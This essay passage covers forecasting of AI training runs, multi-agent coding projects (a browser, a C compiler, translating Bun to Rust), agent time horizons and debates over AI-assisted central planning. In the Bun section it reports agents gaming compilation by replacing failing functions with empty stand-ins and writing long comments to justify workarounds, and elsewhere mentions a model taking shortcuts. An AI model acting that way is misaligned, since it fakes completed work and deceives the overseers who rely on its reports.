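Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests. Later researchers disputed the exact constants, but extrapolating from smaller runs has since worked across much larger differences in compute. In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI wrote that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

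The builders of High Speed 2 could not have made this kind of forecast. One ten-thousandth of the line from London to Birmingham is about 22 metres of railway, and building that much would have revealed little about the ground under the Chilterns or how long it would take to obtain 8,000 consents. A large training run is easier to forecast because it repeats the same operations as a small one on more of the same kind of text. The forecast can still fail if developers change the training method or run out of good data.

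Even a correct forecast of a model's loss leaves a lot unknown about whether the model will be useful. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. When loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94, the typical probability given to the correct token rises from about 13.6% to 14.4%, but nobody could tell from those numbers whether the model can now do bookkeeping.

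A small improvement can also matter a great deal in a long task, because errors compound. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 95% of the time completes the whole task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time. Some skills don't follow a steady trend. According to OpenAI's report, larger models had been getting worse at judging whether a past bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 did it almost perfectly.

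### Large training runs that disappointed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far. Its engineers later said that it had met the target they set two years earlier. But it was slow, and it cost developers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, the company's standard model. OpenAI already had smaller models, trained to reason at length before answering, that did better on hard mathematics and programming. In April the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from developers within three months, because the newer GPT-4.1 was similar or better at many important tasks and cost much less. Like ICOT's machines, GPT-4.5 did roughly what its builders had planned, but something cheaper overtook it.

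Meta had more trouble with Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with about two trillion parameters that it previewed in April 2025 while still training it. The next month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta still hadn't released it by the end of the year. The research firm SemiAnalysis blamed several technical choices, including a way of dividing up long texts that made it harder for the model to reason across the divisions. It also reported that Meta had switched to a new source of training data during the run and struggled to clean it, and that nobody at the company had clear authority to choose between competing research ideas. This is an outsider's account, but the mid-run change of data resembles the FAA's shifting requirements.

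## Large programs written by teams of AI agents

Training produces a single model, but companies can run many copies of it on one large program. Someone has to divide the work among these AI agents and make the pieces fit together, which can cause the same problems that human software teams have. Between January and July 2026, engineers described three such projects: a web browser, a compiler, and the translation of a large program into another programming language. The engineers all worked for companies that sell AI agents and had little reason to write about failed projects, so their accounts are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they succeed.

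### Twenty equal agents and one lock

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, wanted to know whether hundreds of agents could work on one project for weeks. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin writes that its engineers first thought a plan made in advance would be too rigid, so they gave the agents equal status and a shared file. Each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the engineers made each agent take a lock before changing the file, and only one agent could hold the lock at a time.

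Twenty agents then did the work of two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. This kind of coordination delay does not depend on the number of pairs of agents. Suppose each task takes an agent an hour, including 24 minutes holding the lock. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the team finishes at most 2.5 tasks an hour, whether it has twenty agents or two hundred.

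The engineers next let agents read the file freely, and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents made small, safe changes, and none took on a hard part of the program from start to finish. Lin attributes this caution to the lack of a hierarchy. It can't have the same cause as the caution of Soviet managers, who had bonuses and jobs to lose.

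Cursor's third design divided the work between planners and workers. Planners explored the code and wrote tasks, and they could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task at a time. Three hundred agents can form 44,850 pairs, but these workers didn't need to talk to each other. At the end of each cycle, an agent acting as a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh. Hundreds of workers added code to the same program with few conflicts, and in close to a week they wrote over a million lines of a web browser.

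Cursor also removed a layer of management, an "integrator" agent meant to check quality and settle conflicts. The integrator held up more work than it helped, and the workers could already settle conflicts themselves. The choice of model also mattered. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept to a long task better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

Other programmers doubted the result at first because the browser was failing its own automatic checks and Cursor hadn't explained how to build it from the code. Cursor soon added instructions. The programmer Simon Willison followed them and got a working browser, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a commentary with the same title as Lin's post. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison had predicted that somebody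 would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. He was very surprised to see this one so early, though he didn't expect it to compete with Chrome any time soon.

Cursor's staff didn't claim much more than that. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) reports that the chief executive said the browser "kind of works" and that one engineer wouldn't delete Chrome for it. A browser is also easier to build than its size suggests, because public standards describe in great detail what it should do, and Cursor's agents had copies of several of them.

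### A compiler written by sixteen agents

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can carry out. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how he had 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

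Carlini used no planners or judge. Each agent chose its own task, usually the next most obvious problem, and claimed it by creating a small file with the task's name. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the software that stored the shared code made the second one choose again. Each file locked only one task, whereas Cursor's single lock had blocked every agent whenever one of them used it.

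This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could take a different one. Then the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which either works as a whole or doesn't. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler he could trust. He had GCC compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files and used the new compiler only for the rest. If the kernel then ran, the new compiler had handled those remaining files correctly. If it failed, the fault was among them, and he could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. Halving the number of suspect files each time finds one bad file among a thousand in about ten trials. Each agent could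 now look for different bugs in different files.

Carlini's method gave separate feedback on each part of the problem, like the safe in Simon's example, whose dials each click at the correct setting. The parts were still not fully independent, because a few faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

Late in the project, the agents often broke working features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced automatic checks to prevent this, but new features and repairs still frequently broke working code when he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations. He thinks the compiler had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. On ordinary PCs, the compiler still needed GCC for one part of the start-up code, because its own version came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The programs it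 produced were less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off.

The limit depended heavily on the model. The previous version, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* reports objections to the project, including that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and rescuing stuck agents, and that the model had learned from existing compilers. The agents' lack of internet access while they worked doesn't answer the second objection, because the model could have read other compilers' code in training. The project is strong evidence that agents can assemble a large program of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence that they can write a kind of program nobody has written before.

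### Translating Bun in eleven days

Bun is a tool for building and running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and small oversights kept causing leaks and crashes. The language Rust prevents many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust. In May 2026, AI agents did it in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of the company's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

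Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate each common pattern, and this discussion became a written guide for the agents. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Two minutes into the full run, agents that shared a copy of the code ran commands that set aside or erased each other's unfinished work. He banned those commands and spread the agents, about 64 at the peak, over four copies of the code.

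One agent translated each file, two more reviewed the translation for faults, and a fourth fixed them. Few human teams could afford two reviewers for every programmer. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the translator's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong.

The translated code had about 16,000 compilation errors. When Sumner asked the agents to get it to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Stalin's phrase "paper fulfilment" fits because the agents were meeting the target without doing the work. Sumner noticed that they were also writing suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. A few hours later, the agents had stopped.

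Bun's existing tests, which included over a million individual checks, could check the old and new versions equally well. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner adopted the new code on 14 May, after it passed every test on all six types of machine Bun supports.

The tests missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, and his team has since fixed them all. In one case, an agent put in a temporary value of 64 where the old code used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects needed more. The new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one and ran 2–5% faster in Sumner's measurements.

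| | Browser | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | hundreds | 16 | about 64 |
| Time | about a week | two weeks | 11 days |
| Lines of code | over 1 million | 100,000 | about 1 million |
| Cost | – | just under $20,000 | about $165,000 |
| Who divided the work | planner agents | each agent for itself | Sumner's written procedures |

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting the procedures. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Willison (2026) calls the project extremely sophisticated engineering. A less experienced person with the same model might not have managed it.

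### When a team beats a single agent

None of these engineers tested whether a single agent with the same budget would have done as well. Kim, Gu and colleagues made that comparison on smaller tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing, and tried four kinds of team. Agents in an independent team worked separately, and the system simply joined their answers together. In a centralised team, a coordinator handed out work and checked the results. Agents in a decentralised team debated each other, and a hybrid team had both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

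The researchers tested nine models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and its two smaller versions; Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. They tested 260 combinations across six sets of tasks, with one model unavailable for two of the sets. The table gives average success rates, some calculated from the percentage changes the researchers report.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
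|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Using a team changed performance by anywhere from an 80.8% improvement in financial analysis to a 70% decline in Minecraft. In financial analysis, one agent can study a company's filings while another reads news about it, but in Minecraft an agent has to look up a recipe, move the ingredients and make the object, in that order. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the job of checking supplies that every agent could already see, and used much of its computing budget on messages.

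Longer discussions also used up the budget. The number of turns that agents took grew faster than the size of the team, roughly tripling when a team went from three agents to six. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team exceeds three or four agents. This is consistent with Cursor's experience with hundreds of agents, because Cursor's workers didn't talk to each other and the company was willing to use far more computing to finish sooner.

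The study's most quoted result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on records of the agents' runs, not the number of wrong answers. In the summary results, single agents failed on about 53% of tasks and independent teams on 63%, or 1.2 times as often. Checking seems to help, since centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. But once the researchers allowed for other features of each team, error amplification alone no longer clearly predicted success.

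They also fitted an equation to predict how well a given model and team would do. It explained about 37% of the variation in success rates on combinations left out of the fitting. A much simpler equation, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so detailed measurements of coordination added very little. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, had reported 51% for an earlier version with 180 combinations, before the team added two more sets of tasks.

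The full equation did better at ranking, and correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations left out. It did badly on newer models. In web research tests with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did best each time. The broader findings held up better, with 11 of 15 checks fully confirmed. The best team beat a single agent by 7% with GPT-5.2 and by about 40% with the two Gemini models, though choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results makes teams look somewhat better than they are. All three models are older than the ones that built the C compiler and translated Bun.

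Agents don't always need a coordinator. Carlini's agents had none, and in August 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that hundreds of agents had coordinated without a central plan.

### How success falls with the length of a task

METR measures an AI agent by its time horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that success falls as tasks get longer because an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would take. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. The calculation is the same as the earlier hundred-step one, with minutes in place of steps.

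If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the longest task an agent can complete with probability p, we turn the formula round:

t = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

For p = 80% this gives 0.322h, so a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% should have a horizon of about 5 hours at 80%.

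| Chance of success required | Longest task, if the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |

Real models lose reliability faster than this. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times. In 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, a ratio of at least five. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But if the 80% figure is right, Ord's model implies a 50% horizon of under 10 hours.

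One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because the riskiest decisions come early. Ord now leans towards this view. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes him as writing in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate systematically declines.

Zhao points out that horizon figures can't settle this, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose the agent's 50% horizon is 4 hours for half of all tasks and 64 hours for the other half, and the hazard is constant within each task. Across the whole set, success falls to 80% at about 2.7 hours and to 50% at about 12 hours, a ratio of 4.5. As tasks get longer, the agent's successes come increasingly from the easy half, so the overall hazard seems to decline even though it is constant within each task.

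If an agent is run several times on each task and always succeeds at some tasks but never at others, the variation in success comes mostly from differences between the tasks. Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs this way and, for five leading models in an older set of results, found evidence against a hazard that falls or stays constant. With METR's newer set, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's method also relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, so the question remains open.

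Bun's translation succeeded even though it would have taken people far longer than 16 hours. Ord's model applies when a single mistake ruins a task, and Sumner had arranged the work so that most mistakes would not ruin it. In a project of 1,000 tasks that would each take a person two hours, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete each task 91.7% of the time, so the chance of all 1,000 succeeding at the first attempt is almost zero. If tests catch every failure and another agent tries again, the project needs only about 1,090 attempts. If the tests miss one failure in ten, the finished program contains about nine hidden faults.

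A team's tests can therefore matter more than the length of the tasks its agents can complete. But this depends on dividing the work into parts that can be checked separately, as Hora's watchmaking did.

### Code that waits for release

Writing code is only part of producing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases had risen by only 30%. Downloads showed no matching increase.

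A simple example produces a similar gap. Suppose a release takes ten weeks, of which four are spent writing code and six deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, the four weeks shrink to about 1.4 and the release takes 7.4 weeks. The company can then make 35% more releases. Even if writing the code took no time, it could make only 67% more than before. The gap may also have other explanations, since some of the extra code may not be worth releasing and the 180% increase is the top of the range.

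Bun followed this pattern. The agents finished in 11 days, and Anthropic began using the new version in its coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June. Willison (2026) found that on 19 July, 66 days after Sumner adopted the code, it still wasn't in an ordinary release of Bun, though anybody could get a test version. By then the new code was running on millions of machines inside Claude Code. Sumner's team spent part of the time on 11 rounds of security review and on running programs that feed Bun strange input around the clock to make it crash. AI agents did much of this checking too, but people reviewed the resulting fixes. Two months of caution seems reasonable for a tool that other companies depend on.

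### Which human failures returned

Teams of AI agents ran into the coordination problems of large human projects almost immediately, and the remedies were mostly familiar ones such as hierarchy, separate tasks and written procedures. Bad incentives also reappeared, in a milder form. Soviet leaders never managed to stop false reporting, but Sumner needed only a few hours to stop agents from filling Bun with empty functions. The agents had no careers or budgets to defend, and he could change all their instructions at once. He did have to notice the problem first, and agents that hid their workarounds better would have been harder to correct.

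Agents also lack local knowledge. Unlike human staff, Carlini's agents began each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they first had to find out how far the project had got. He told them to keep detailed notes for their successors. Notes don't capture everything, but a new agent can use them without taking up a colleague's time, which removes one of the causes of Brooks's law. Lin found that new agents could still make progress on the browser after it had passed a million lines. Carlini's agents also had no sense of time and would run tests for hours, so he gave them a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, with a different sample for each agent.

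Nobody has yet stopped late changes from breaking other parts of a program. Such breakages were still common in the compiler when Carlini wrote about it early in 2026. A few months later, Sumner's much larger project had only 19 known faults of this general kind. But he had a newer model, far more tests and an easier task, since he was translating a program that already worked, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

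All three teams were also copying something that already existed, so they could check the agents' work against public standards, another compiler or an older version of the same program. The FAA had nothing comparable to check the Advanced Automation System against. Sixty-four agents could have rewritten the electronic flight strips overnight each time somebody changed the format, but the FAA would still have had to decide which format it wanted.

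## Whether AI could make central planning work

Economic planners have no earlier correct version of an economy to check a plan against, unlike the agents that translated Bun, which could check their work against an older program. Some socialists have argued since long before modern AI that planning was held back mainly by a shortage of computing power that no longer exists. Some people now argue that AI could also give planners the local knowledge that Hayek thought they could never have.

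### Ten million products in seventeen minutes

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell set out a detailed plan for a computerised socialist economy in their 1993 book *Towards a New Socialism*. *How (Not) to Economically Plan in the Age of Climate Crisis* (Flores, 2023) credits the book with reviving the debate about planning. Planners would set targets in physical quantities, such as tons and litres, and value each product by the hours of work needed to make it, including the work that went into the inputs. A loaf that takes three minutes to bake and uses flour that took four minutes to produce would be valued at seven minutes.

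Workers would earn labour certificates for their hours and spend them on consumer goods. Shops would cancel each certificate when a customer used it, so nobody could save up and buy a factory. If shoppers were willing to pay three hours' worth of certificates for a toy that took two hours to make, planners would order more of those toys.

In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) estimated how long a mid-1980s supercomputer would need to work out the labour cost of ten million products. The same calculation gives the total output of each product needed to supply a chosen list of final goods.

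| Method | Running time |
|---|---|
| Exact solution by the standard method | about 1.5 million years |
| Twenty rounds of approximation | about 3 years |
| Twenty rounds, using only each product's direct inputs | about 17 minutes |

The rounds of approximation work like those in the steel and coal example. The last method is much faster because it ignores pairs of products that have no direct connection. A bakery, for example, uses perhaps a hundred of the 10 million products, including flour and electricity.

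This doesn't contradict Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years, which was for finding the best possible plan. Cottrell and Cockshott's method only finds a plan that balances, after somebody has decided what final goods the country should have. Computers are now far faster than in the 1980s, so the size of this smaller calculation is no longer a good objection to planning.

The method still needs about a billion figures, since each of ten million products has around a hundred inputs. Cottrell and Cockshott accept that their running times leave out gathering the data. They propose that every enterprise keep a spreadsheet of its inputs and outputs on a cheap computer connected to a national network. As with Glushkov's proposed network, managers could still enter false figures.

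AI could catch some of these lies. Software that examined satellite photographs of Guangdong in 1958 could easily have rejected a reported rice yield of 450 tons per hectare. Hidden capacity is harder to detect, because a machine that a manager deliberately runs slowly looks much like one that can't run faster.

### Walmart and outside prices

In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that companies such as Walmart and Amazon are already large planned economies. Walmart's stores don't bid against each other for stock from its warehouses. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Walmart linked all its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 had a system that wrote each store's orders automatically. Managers at head office decided which products each store would sell and how many it would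 get.

The usual reply is that Walmart plans using prices it didn't set. When its buyers negotiate with a toothpaste manufacturer, they can compare the offer with what other manufacturers charge. They can also compare the rent of a warehouse with the cost of extra lorry journeys, because other firms compete for both. Mises made this exception for nationalised firms inside a market economy. If Walmart owned every factory, farm and shop in the world, it would have no outside prices to use.

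Planners could replace some of these prices with shadow prices like those in Kantorovich's method, but they would first need to know what every supplier can do. Today Walmart doesn't need to know how a manufacturer makes toothpaste, only what it charges. A manufacturer that exaggerates its costs risks losing the order to a competitor.

Walmart's success is therefore good evidence that one head office can coordinate thousands of shops and that size alone doesn't make planning break down, though it does little to show that planners could do without markets altogether.

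### Two café managers and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument begins with a small business in which two local managers each run a café and a headquarters can coordinate them. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they bargain over the income.

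Ownership matters because a manager who could earn a good living without headquarters can demand a larger share. People tend to put in too little effort because each gets only part of the benefit, so an arrangement that encourages more effort produces more in total.

The model divides the income by the Shapley value, which pays each of the three people the average of what they add to the business across every possible order of joining. Because the managers can't work together without headquarters, a manager who joins before headquarters adds only what she could earn alone. This happens in half the orders. In a sixth, she joins when only headquarters is there, and in the remaining third she joins last.

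Two numbers determine how ownership affects a manager's effort. The local autonomy share, α, is the fraction of her extra effort's value that she could get by running her own café without headquarters. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which her effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one.

Suppose some extra effort is worth £60 when the manager and headquarters run her café together. If α is 0.2, it is worth £12 when she runs the café alone. If λ is 1.8, it is worth £108 when headquarters can also use the other café. The manager's reward, leaving out the third that is the same under both arrangements, is

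Headquarters owns both cafés: 108/6 = £18
Each manager owns her café: 60/6 + 12/2 = £16

She therefore works harder if headquarters owns the cafés. In general, central ownership encourages more effort from managers when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

λ > 1 + 3α

When α is 0.2, λ must exceed 1.6. If she could get half the value by herself, λ would have to exceed 2.5. Headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can sometimes produce more even when λ is below the threshold.

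So far, headquarters has been able to run a café without its manager's local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next assume that each café is useless without that knowledge, and that the manager can't pass it on. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager is working with it, the second café adds nothing. That part of the bargain then has no coordination gain, so the manager's reward falls.

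| Reward for the same extra effort | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge can be transferred | £18 | £16 |
| Local knowledge can't be transferred | £10 | £16 |

Headquarters now works equally hard under either arrangement, because its cafés are worthless without the managers. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is. Hayek reached the same conclusion, but he was mostly concerned with how quickly and sensibly people could respond to change, while the result here follows from bargaining and effort.

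### What AI changes

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will move many businesses from the second row of the table to the first. It can turn paper records into searchable data, learn experienced workers' habits from recordings and transcripts, and find patterns nobody had noticed. They suggest that a distant head office with detailed sales data may now know more than a local shopkeeper about which customers always buy peppermint ice cream.

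AI could also let headquarters deal with more places at once. The model allows for this by supposing that headquarters can process only K of its N cafés. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a hundred cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle only ten of them, 2.4 if it can handle fifty, and 1.2 if it can handle them all.

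They accept that some decisions will stay local. AI trained on past data may do badly in rare situations, a distant computer may be too slow to respond, and people may want a human judge or doctor however capable the AI is. They expect the first two exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

One weakness of the model is that it doesn't account for lying. Headquarters either has the manager's knowledge or doesn't, but a real manager has good reason to withhold some of what she knows if she sees that recording it will weaken her position. The model also assumes that members of the firm can bargain and earn money elsewhere. If the state owned every café, the bargaining would be different, because a manager who left would have no other café owner to work for.

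### Evidence from shops

In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the manager's job was to "execute the plan – not to plan". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as an early case of computers moving decisions to the centre.

They also point to the growth of large firms. Businesses with a single shop accounted for about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 but only a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Other studies they cite found that firms that spent more on information technology grew larger.

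This is consistent with their theory, but nearly all of it happened before modern AI. Large retailers also grew because they could demand lower prices from suppliers and buy competitors. A large company can still let its local managers make decisions, so market share is only a rough measure of centralisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not continue. In the one direct test they mention, Anthropic let a language model run a small shop. It lost money after the model made some very bad decisions.

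The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could have the opposite effect. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much of a café chain's unwritten knowledge is already at headquarters, where people know about marketing and supply chains, while the local manager often follows a manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge available to everyone, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can also flow outwards, but they still expect the centralising effect to be stronger where businesses depend heavily on each other.

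Coordination doesn't always require central ownership. Amazon provides payment and logistics services to independent sellers on its marketplace, but they still choose what to sell, so Amazon is a less clear example of a planned economy than Walmart's warehouses.

Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly. He cites a survey finding that 40% of working-age American adults had used generative AI by late 2024, and says Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why more powerful AI would spread less widely. But wide use doesn't guarantee that users will be independent. If a million café owners rent the same model from one company, that company can raise its prices, watch what they all do and influence their decisions.

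Goldfarb has "quibbles" with applying the model to socialism and command economies at all. These seem right, because the disagreement so far is about whether firms will become larger. Even very large firms would also still buy from each other at market prices.

### Power and prediction

The economist Daron Acemoglu worries mainly about who would control an AI planner. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, he argues that Stalin had enough information about the Ukrainian famine and used it to take as much grain as possible. A better computer would have helped him do this more efficiently. Evidence from the Soviet archives about Stalin's aims supports the general point. Acemoglu's argument is a strong objection to giving one authority so much power, but it doesn't show that a planner with good aims would fail.

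Acemoglu also doubts that AI could collect all the knowledge that matters, and he thinks companies such as Google and Microsoft already centralise too much information. Defenders of free markets have often cited Hayek against regulation, but Acemoglu draws on Hayek to suggest that regulation may now be necessary to keep information and power dispersed.

The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that people's lives depend on too many interacting causes for AI to forecast them well. In one test, 160 research teams used machine learning and years of detailed data to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. Their models did only slightly better than chance.

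But planners often don't need to predict what individuals will do. Suppose 10,000 households each have an even chance of buying a loaf today. Nobody can say which ones will, but the total will be between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time.

The forecast works only if households decide independently. If a rumour of a shortage sends everyone to the bakery at once, it will be badly wrong. Sunstein's argument is therefore strongest for fashions, panics and new products, where people copy each other. Firms in a market can't predict these well either, but when forty firms make forty different guesses, some are likely to be prepared, whereas a single planner's mistake affects every shop.

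### Products nobody has asked for

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey contrasts Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's centrally controlled electronics city, with Silicon Valley, where many firms could try different ideas. He thinks central control does most damage to innovation. On his account, central planners could manage standard production but did badly when technology was changing and nobody knew what would work. He makes a similar case about Japan, whose car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980. Japanese companies were very good at improving existing processes but fell behind when the most important innovations were in software.

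Part of Frey's evidence about AI is out of date. He argued that making language models larger wasn't enough, because they scored only about 5% on the ARC reasoning benchmark. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name scored 97.5% on the original version of the benchmark. Frey's historical argument doesn't depend on this example.

The Manhattan Project is a partial exception to Frey's argument, since a central authority paid for several competing routes to a bomb. But its director, Leslie Groves, knew what he wanted to build. A planner who wants better consumer goods can't list all the routes to them in advance, and an inventor whose idea the planner rejects has nobody else to ask for money.

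Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* argues, more fundamentally, that some knowledge doesn't exist until people trade and compete. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 because its co-founder, Akio Morita, had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, even though the company's market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People discovered they wanted a Walkman partly because they could buy one, so even perfect data about their wishes in 1978 might not have revealed that demand.

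The essay also uses a story by the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother buys a toy for five dollars to calm her baby, then realises that it is only marbles in a plastic container. She had both at home and could have made the toy for less than a dollar. She knew all the relevant facts but hadn't noticed what she could do with them. A central planner could likewise have every fact about marbles in a database and still not think of making the toy.

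An AI planner wouldn't have to rely on old data, though. It could suggest thousands of new products, make five hundred of each, and see which ones people bought. It might also notice more uses for everyday objects, such as marbles, than a tired person does. Planners would therefore need real experiments and customers who are free not to buy, but the argument doesn't show that they would need private ownership.

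It is harder to see how the planner would decide which experiments to pay for. Morita could overrule his colleagues because he ran the company, and Sony would have lost its own money if he had been wrong. A state planner could keep funding a failing product with public money for years, as Soviet ministries did with failing factories.

### A simulated planner that won every time

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with markets in a computer simulation. Each simulated world had 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner used demand figures with an average error of about 3% to work out how much each industry should produce. In the ordinary market, firms changed their output and prices over ten rounds. A second market had steadier prices and more backup supply.

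The simulation gave each system a score called its loss, where lower is better. The loss combined eleven measures, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of people's rights.

| Average loss | Planner | Market with more backup | Ordinary market |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten worlds | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Five held-out worlds | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| A hundred extra worlds | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

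The planner beat both markets in every world. A search program also found no conditions that would make the planner lose, although it took only 18 steps in each of five kinds of world.

Fernández Salguero doesn't conclude that planning is better, because several of his simulation's design choices favoured the planner:

- The program assigned firms to industries at random and didn't allow new ones to enter. In a typical world, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm at all.
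- The planner knew how much each industry needed from the others. Firms didn't use this information or buy inputs from each other.
- The planner had a rule to supply essential goods first, which the score rewarded. The markets had no such rule.
- The program set the planner's rights violations to zero before the simulation began.
- Four of the five kinds of held-out world had also appeared among the first ten.

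The score also counted everything an industry produced as if it reached final users. In the earlier steel and coal example, planners who produced 100 tons of each would have received a full score, even though only 90 tons of steel and 50 tons of coal were left for final users.

In a simulated fuel crisis, 78% of demand for essential goods went unmet in the ordinary market, compared with 8% under the planner. The market's large shortfall is unsurprising when two in five industries have no producer and nobody can start a new firm. The missing firms alone make the comparison unfair.

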